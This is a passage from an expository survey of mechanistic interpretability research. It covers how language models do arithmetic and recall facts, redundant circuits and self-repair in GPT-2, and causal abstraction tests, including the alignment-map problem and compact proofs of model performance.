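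Llama also sometimes computes the correct sum but gives the wrong answer. It fails on "twenty months after October", for example. Among the months questions it got wrong, patching into an addition prompt recovered the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of interventions. In those cases the addition had worked, and the error came from converting the sum to a month.

"First Llama computes 14, then it converts 14 to February" is therefore a fair description of the two main stages. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the conversion works, and they studied only this model. They also had to make the circles ten times their natural size to control the answer by changing positions on them, which suggests that other signals contribute to the answer.

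### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large, unordered collection of narrow rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer.

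"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a given operation, and 91% of these neurons matched at least one rule the researchers had defined. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29%, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied. The model still answered most of these problems correctly because other rules also supported the right answers.

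The models' mistakes also fit this account. Problems a model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so the mistakes don't seem to come from having too few rules. But total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

Much of the disagreement comes from the level of description rather than the choice of models, since Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 can be described as following a narrow rule or as detecting a position on the circle of period 10. Claude's last-digit pathway can be described in either way too. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers likewise found features that circles don't describe well, such as one for sums that begin with 95.

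The remaining disagreement is over whether these parts are regular enough to count as one algorithm. The groups in layer 18 of Llama are more orderly than "bag" suggests, but they cover only one layer and one operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm in Llama than in the other two models, and they allow that a model may use it together with other methods. Tokenisation also matters, because all the models in these two papers read a number such as 158 as one token, whereas Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately and must combine the digits somehow. None of these accounts describes a model that works through the digits from right to left and carries.

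### Weak contributions to a fact

Models also combine partial results when they recall facts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found several distinct mechanisms behind factual recall, none sufficient alone. Their contributions added up to the correct answer, and the sum was much more robust than any single contribution. The dataset was small, but the paper identified mechanisms that earlier, narrower studies had missed.

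In later work at Anthropic, an 18-layer research model given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" assigned "basketball" a probability of 65%. One pathway, starting from "plays" and "sport", raised the scores of sports in general, while another, starting from the name, raised the score of basketball in particular. Suppressing either pathway had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other pathway.

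Adding scores can work like requiring two conditions at once. Suppose there are only three candidates, and the pathways contribute these invented amounts:

| Candidate | From "sport" | From "Michael Jordan" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| football | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chicago | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With either pathway alone, softmax gives "basketball" a probability of about 47%, tied with another candidate. With both pathways, the probability is about 79%. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so when two pathways add their scores, the ratios multiply. A candidate with moderate support from both pathways therefore gets a higher probability than a candidate with the same support from only one.

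### When the contributions disagree

Pathways that add to the same scores can also work against each other. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9" by default, but other features, which respond to the form of the expression, help the model use 9 as an intermediate result instead.

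Syllogisms may involve a similar conflict between logical form and what a model has learned about the world. In "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers," the conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since things other than flowers also need water. People often accept such arguments because the conclusion is plausible, and language models show the same bias.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) identified a circuit that processes the form of syllogisms regardless of their content. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the types of syllogism on which the models were at least 60% accurate. The paper also found that attention heads outside this circuit, which encode common-sense knowledge, partly contaminate its result. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), researchers altered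 models' activations during the forward pass, which made the answers depend less on plausibility and improved accuracy.

Suppose the circuit for logical form adds 1.5 to the score of "invalid", while knowledge about roses adds 2 to the score of "valid". The model would answer "valid" even though the circuit had processed the form correctly. The finding of "contamination" doesn't establish that plausibility outweighs logic in any given case, but because it could, we can't infer from a wrong answer that the model lacks a sound procedure. Queloz and Beckmann make this point about language models in general, and add that a correct answer may come from many mechanisms, none of which amounts to understanding by itself.

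### How to describe a joint result

A short, accurate description of how Claude computed the sum would be that one pathway estimated the sum as near 92, another determined that its last digit was 5, and the two results together gave 95. This description includes both partial results without implying that either depends on the other.

The sentence "First Claude estimated that the sum was near 92, then it worked out that the last digit was 5" describes two real partial results, but it suggests that the second step used the first. If it had, suppressing the rough-estimate pathway should have disrupted the last-digit pathway, and it didn't. Reversing the order would make the description no more or less accurate. Even if the rough estimate appeared a few layers earlier, the last digit would still not depend on it.

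"Then" is accurate within each pathway, where the lookup feature depends on the digits and the feature for the sum depends on the lookup. If we divide each pathway into three steps, there are 20 ways to merge the two into a single list while keeping each pathway's steps in order. A step-by-step account can present only one of these lists, and nothing in the network favours it over the other 19.

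## Backup components and several circuits for one task

Claude needs both pathways to add 36 and 59, but in other tasks, components duplicate one another's work. A model may then give the same answer after researchers remove a part it was using, and several sets of parts may each be enough for the task.

### The John and Mary circuit

The best-known example is how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and explained it with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

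| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before each position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to detect the repeated "John" by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John" |
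| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers favour |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do little normally, but copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Most of this can be described as a sequence in which the model detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. The second step works by Q-composition, in which the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. But the model detects the repetition in two parallel ways, and the sequence leaves out the last two groups, which make up 10 of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues' tests supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

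The negative name movers seem to make the model worse at this task, but at least one of them, head 7 in layer 10, improves its predictions on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, found that if earlier layers already favour a token that appears in the context, this head lowers that token's score. This reduces indiscriminate copying and makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall.

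### Why removing a head can understate its role

The backup name movers become active when researchers ablate the main ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) describes the same kind of compensation for whole attention layers. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without dropout, so it does not require dropout, a training method that rewards spare capacity by switching off random parts of a network.

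Compensation is usually incomplete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models and found that the rest of the network restored only part of the lost effect. The amount restored varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the network overcorrected. Some of the repair doesn't involve backup heads. Layer normalisation can enlarge the remaining contributions when one is deleted. Copy suppression also contributes, because there is less copying to suppress once a name mover is gone. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

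The next table uses invented numbers to show how these effects mislead an experimenter. Each entry is a contribution to the lead of "Mary" over "John".

| Component | Normal run | Name mover ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Negative name mover | −1 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2.2** |

The name mover contributed 3, but removing it reduces the lead by only 0.8. Removing the backup head alone reduces the lead by 0.2, so someone who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Removing both reduces the lead to 0.4. This loss of 2.6 is far more than the two separate losses combined.

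An experimenter can prevent the compensation by holding the later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. The loss is then the full 3. This measures what the head contributed in the normal run, which is what a step-by-step account of that run needs. The smaller loss with compensation is also correct, but it measures how well the model manages without the head.

### Several routes to a written answer

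Redundancy also appears when a model writes out its reasoning. Dutta and colleagues (2024) traced the computation inside Llama-2 7B as it worked through what Pan and colleagues call multi-step ontology queries, which are questions about which categories belong to which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that several pathways wrote the answer token to the residual stream at the same time, taking it from different parts of the context: the reasoning the model had just written, the question, and the worked examples in the prompt.

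A reader of the written reasoning sees only one of these sources. If the model can also get the answer from the question, deleting a written step may not change the answer. The pathways write the same token at the same time, but this doesn't establish that they are functionally interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them. The answer may depend on the sum of their contributions, as "basketball" did in the earlier example.

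In Llama-2, the heads that Dutta and colleagues had identified for one subtask, inductive reasoning, were enough to keep accuracy above 90% on the others. Single heads therefore took part in several subtasks, and the model also had several pathways for one answer.

### Two circuits that share 96 edges

If single heads have backups, whole circuits might have alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 edges. Each edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one, with separate edges for a head's query, key and value inputs.

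They searched for standalone circuits, which they call sheaves. A standalone circuit has to do the task when every edge outside it carries zero. The search gives each edge an adjustable probability of being kept, and training changes these probabilities to minimise

**task error + edges kept + failure of completeness + edges reused**

with a weight on each term. The completeness term favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. The last term is Chen and colleagues' addition, and penalises edges that an earlier search has already selected. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

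For the John and Mary task, the method produced these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means giving the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%. This is easier than naming the right person outright, which GPT-2 small did 79.7% of the time in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Chen and colleagues also kept only sentences that the full model gets right.

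Of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, 96 appear in both, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real overlap is about twice that, but still small.

The figure is low partly because of the penalty. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search without it, changing only the random starting point, they obtained circuits of 897 and 971 edges that shared 292, an overlap of 18.5%. That is far more than the roughly 27 shared edges expected by chance, but most of the edges still differed. They warn against taking an overlap of about 20% as evidence that the method has found the one true mechanism.

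The two circuits overlap by 64.2% when one counts heads and MLPs instead of edges, but this doesn't show that the same components matter in both. Each circuit contains around 70% of all components, so two random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

Overlap was also low for other tasks. Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits for several kinds of grammatical agreement, such as choosing "herself" after "Margaret is describing", and for filling in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. Every circuit was at least 91% accurate, and the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%.

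### Twenty circuits and three common edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. With the penalty, the circuits for the John and Mary task had 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6% on average. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

They take this as evidence against a common core. But adding more circuits can never increase the number of edges they all share, and twenty random sets of edges of this size would almost certainly share none. Together, the random sets would cover around 14,000 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did. The 11 shared edges alone also achieve over 90% accuracy on the task when everything else is set to zero.

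By searching within these 11 edges, Chen and colleagues reduced the circuit to three, which form a single chain:

1. The input goes to the MLP in the first layer.
2. That MLP's output goes to the value part of head 7 in layer 10.
3. That head's output goes directly to the model's output.

This chain is 86.7% accurate by itself, and initial results suggested that it was also necessary. Removing its three edges from the circuits already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded those edges found no circuit above 80%.

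Chen and colleagues reject this conclusion because good circuits without the three edges exist for each of the two word orders in the dataset. The repeated name comes first in one order ("Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to") and second in the other ("Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to").

However, each order on its own is an easier task, because the answer is always in the same position. It is the second name in the sentence for the first order, and the first name for the second order. A circuit could therefore succeed by using position alone, without detecting which name is repeated. The experiment shows that the model can handle each half of the dataset without these edges, but not that it can do the original task without them.

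Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to between 31% and 32% when they removed any two, and to 31.2% when they removed all three. This result is hard to explain if the edges work only as a chain, because removing one should then stop the signal as completely as removing two.

Repeating the twenty searches on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, again produced circuits for the John and Mary task that had little in common, with 39 shared edges out of 11,470. But these circuits were larger and less accurate, averaging 2,215 edges and 79.6% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that many good circuits exist.

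### Does the model use the circuits that a search finds?

Backup heads are mostly idle until another component fails. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that all of their circuits are present and active when the model runs normally. They also prove that such alternative circuits exist under certain assumptions. But their experiments ran each circuit with the rest of the network set to zero, which never happens in normal use.

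The completeness test does use the rest of the model, and accuracy falls to roughly 46% when a circuit is removed. But all twenty circuits contain the same three edges, and removing only those lowers accuracy to 31%. Any circuit that contains them would probably pass this test, whatever its other 900 or so edges do.

Circuits A and B raise a similar doubt. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Either B depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the remaining parts of the network interfere with it. In both cases, B does not work independently of A.

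The search also has roughly 2^7,200 ways to choose 1,158 edges from 32,500, so choosing edges is a form of training, even though the weights don't change. Drori's similar search, described earlier, found an accurate circuit for a rule the model had never learned.

The three-edge circuit may be another example. Its head is the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues studied, which normally lowers the score of "Mary". In the circuit, no edge leads to the head's query or key, so the head should give all 14 tokens in the sentence equal weight. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If the head lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers the score of "John" twice as much, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

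This explanation is inferred from the wiring, not from an experiment, but it shows how a circuit can solve a task without revealing how the full model solves it. In the full model, the head's query depends on what earlier layers predict, and the head suppresses the answer "Mary". With nearly everything else set to zero, the same head would produce "Mary" by a crude count of names.

The results also vary with how strictly a circuit must imitate the model. Chen and colleagues tested this with two other search methods:

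| Search method | Condition | Edges in all circuits | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removed edges carry values from another input | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | Removed edges carry zero | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning | Match the model's probabilities for every token | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning | Choose the right name | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |

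ACDC removes edges one by one when this barely changes the output, and its runs differed only in the order in which it processed the heads within a layer. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep, much as Chen and colleagues' method does. For both methods, the circuits are much more similar under the first condition, which keeps the computation closer to the full model's.

Chen and colleagues suggest that matching every probability makes the search keep edges unrelated to the task. That is plausible, but requiring only the right name also leaves more room for circuits that pick it in a new way. Even under the stricter conditions, fewer than a third of the edges appear in every circuit, so the case against a unique circuit doesn't rest only on setting values to zero. There is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 runs twenty different circuits whenever it processes a sentence about John and Mary.

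Queloz and Beckmann's conclusion doesn't depend on this stronger claim. They argue that when a reliable circuit for a task is inactive, it is a mistake to infer that nothing reliable produced the answer, because another circuit may also be sufficient for the task. They call this mistake the localisation fallacy.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model sees a random sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated tokens, then "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They built separate datasets from rare, common and intermediate words, plus a control set that followed natural word frequencies, all using the same copying rule. They then used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

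The circuits for words of different frequencies contained different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found only with rare words also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between inputs from different groups confirmed that they were interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent specialisation "phantom specialisation" and conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of edges.

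A finding of no difference is only useful if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and one for using a memorised pairing. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference in those models. The copying result is still limited because the tests could have missed differences in accuracy of one or two percentage points and didn't examine separate token positions or features within a component.

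The result also depends on testing only the edges in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because much of that accuracy came from the extra edges.

Niu co-wrote both this paper and Chen and colleagues', and the two results are compatible. In both, most edges vary from one search to the next, but a small shared set performs most of the task. Chen and colleagues' circuits could all implement "find the repeated name and choose the other" through different edges. Neither their low overlap nor their accuracy alone settles whether they do. Swapping internal states between the circuits, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did between groups of words, would test this more directly.

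### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite error is to find a single circuit where the model uses several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this error deliberately in Llama 3.1 8B. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They scored each circuit by

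**faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_full − *m*_empty)**

where *m* is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one for the circuit, for the model with every component ablated, and for the full model. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a negative score means that it does worse than no circuit at all. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
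|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the first two circuits works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit works well on both because it combines edges from each. Of its edges, 15% come only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the boxes circuit, and 28% from both. The method averages each edge's importance over all the examples, so it can return only one circuit, and a high score doesn't indicate that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

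Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as versions with three people instead of two or with passive sentences, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. The table covers 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
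|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, it may contain everything the other variant needs and more. The totals depend heavily on the boxes task, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. In that task, the object's position made a large difference. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

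Every pair for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding on a similar copying task. For the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions, so the circuit for one form of the sentence may not explain another.

Edge overlap poorly predicted these results. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that worked in neither direction, 55% for one-way pairs and 54% for two-way pairs. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, because similar patterns of importance don't prove a shared mechanism.

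Franco and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits for the John and Mary task one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that these circuits fell into families by sentence template. The same name mover could receive entirely different internal signals in different templates and still copy the right name. So "a head copies the remaining name" can accurately describe a step the model takes on all of these sentences, even when no single account of how the head finds that name fits them all.

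## Testing a simplified account against the network

The account "the model finds the repeated name and chooses the other" leaves out nearly everything GPT-2 does with a sentence about John and Mary. Omissions are acceptable, since any account short enough to read has them, but the steps that remain should correspond to causes in the network. Researchers test this by making the same change to the account and to the network and comparing the results.

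### Matching changes

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. The usual test is a form of patching.

Suppose a network computes *a* + *b* + *c*, and someone proposes that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. For the input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9. If we insert this value into the first calculation, the account predicts 9 + 3 = 12. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), record the state that supposedly holds *S*, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). The account passes this test if the network also answers 12.

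One success is weak evidence. Each number in the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so swapping any two of them would give 12. Taking the state from (4, 6, 11) instead separates the possibilities:

| What the patched state holds | Answer, state from (4, 5, 6) | Answer, state from (4, 6, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| ***a* + *b*** | **12** | **13** |
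| *a* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 18 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 21 |

Even success on every pair of inputs would not prove that the network had already added *a* and *b*. The state might hold the two numbers separately, with a later layer adding all three. Patching would then carry both numbers across and produce the same answers. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to look for a part of the state that changes *a* without changing *b*.

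### Translating between the account and the network

The network may have no neuron that holds only the variable *S*. Suppose two neurons hold *S* + *c* and *S* − *c*, and the network reads its answer from the first. Their values are (6, 0) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) for (4, 5, 6). Patching only the first neuron changes the answer from 6 to 15, and patching only the second leaves it at 6, so neither neuron passes the test.

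But half the sum of the two neuron values is *S*, and half their difference is *c*. Written as (*S*, *c*), the two states are (3, 3) and (9, 6). Replacing only *S* in the first state with its value from the second gives (9, 3), which corresponds to neuron values of (12, 6), and the network outputs 12. The account is correct, but the test shows this only when the neuron values are converted to *S* and *c* before the replacement.

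*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this translation an alignment map. Researchers often find one by training it until the patched network gives the answers that the account predicts. They then measure how often the patched network and the account agree on new pairs of inputs, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. The strictest definitions of causal abstraction require agreement under every possible change, but in practice researchers patch in only values that actual inputs produce.

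The map in the example is linear, since it only adds, subtracts and rescales. Most studies use linear maps because they assume that models store information as directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when it can be nonlinear.

### When the translation does the work

Under five assumptions, a suitable map provably exists between any algorithm for a task and any network. The network must perform the task, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give each input a different state and have some state leading to each possible answer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

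These assumptions make the result less surprising. If every input produces a different state, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the state and compute any variable in the account. It can also convert the variables back into a state that leads the network to the predicted answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the map does the calculation.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using the John and Mary task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their account had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With a flexible non-linear map, agreement was near perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that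 the network solves the task.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the network matched the account almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the first step. With linear maps, the match approached perfection only in the fully trained model, and scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

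Flexible maps did not always produce high agreement. Agreement on the test sentences was low when they used different names from the training sentences. In a separate task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, agreement for one of the three accounts stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps for features that researchers have reason to think are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They also consider it important that a map works on unseen inputs. Their experiments suggest training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network as a further control. If the simplified account agrees with the untrained copy just as well, that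 agreement can't be evidence of what the network learned.

### Thousands of accounts of a tiny network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique account either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has several formulas, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

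The researchers first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent from layer to layer. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

Two different accounts of a neuron can both fit all of its values. For example, a neuron whose value is *a* + *b* is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count any value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes "and".

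Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and looking for its intermediate values in the network. They tested two of the 56 candidate formulas by patching. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements of their intermediate values.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading.

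The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because the same formula in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different locations need not mean different mechanisms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an account has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling significantly after four gates.

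A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network therefore has at least that many, unless its earlier layers contain no valid circuit. The experiments don't cover transformers, but the circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 overlapped by only 4.1%, which suggests that circuit locations are not unique in transformers either.

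Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the explanation with the fewest parts, but this did not single one out. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest requiring an account to cover all of the network's states and give causal reasons for anything it excludes, or requiring it to pass several kinds of test. A third option is to accept more than one explanation if each is good enough for a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model. That would be reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't tell us which sequence of steps the network carried out.

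### What a shorter proof costs

Another test of an account is whether it helps someone prove that the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. On average, they are right for 99.92% of inputs.

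The simplified account is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so a number that is 5 larger than another gets nearly 500 times the weight.

One way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which gives the exact figure but requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the simplified account to avoid most of that computation. It must assume that whatever the account leaves out takes the value that would reduce accuracy most, so it gives a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

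| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the head | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but find the worst case for each part separately | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that are built from a sequence's numbers and keep its largest and last number, it is also right on the full sequence. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The third proof also assumes the worst about numbers well below the maximum instead of checking each one. It is only 16 times shorter than the second but lowers the guarantee by another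 25 points. Some versions with further shortcuts guaranteed almost nothing.

The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row. A guarantee of 70.2% means that someone who knew only the account could be sure the network was at least 70.2% accurate, not that the account is 70.2% true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method therefore assesses accuracy and simplicity together.

The last two rows differ because parts of a network often depend on the same variable. Suppose one part contributes 10 when another contributes 0, and 0 when the other contributes 10. Their sum is always 10, but taking the worst case for each part separately gives a sum of 0. A list of what each part does would not be enough to show that the sum never changes. Gross and colleagues reduced the error from treating parts separately by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the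 other before looking for the worst case.

### Why small leftovers add up

An account can describe nearly everything a component does and still support only a weak proof. In these networks, the component that makes larger numbers attract more attention is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so Gross and colleagues could replace the table of attention scores with that one component with little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when they simplified each matrix separately to save work, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

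The leftover errors have no known pattern. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they partly cancel and typically sum to about 0.1. A proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses crosscoders, the feature dictionaries that cover several layers at once, to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. Its limit on the error grows from layer to layer by the rule

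**new limit = *K* × old limit + error added by this layer**

where *K* is the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is about 41, even if the real error never comes near that.

Part of the added error comes from interactions between features at the same neuron, which a description of one feature at a time leaves out. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron made up only 30% of the total feature input on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate this input raised the share to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's states. The method gives useful guarantees for single MLP layers, but not yet for a whole model.

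Better explanations improve the trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a more detailed account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gave a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length. The networks learned group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. The proof compares each network with an idealised version of itself. If the idealised version favours the right answer by 3, and the differences between the two versions can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must favour it by at least 1. Using the same work to prove a limit on the networks' loss, which also depends on how confident their answers are, was less successful.

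### Idealised explanations

The account of the largest-number networks is wrong in some details. For example, attention also depends slightly on a number's position. When Gross and colleagues removed this dependence, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so an explanation can leave out position and still describe what matters for the answer.

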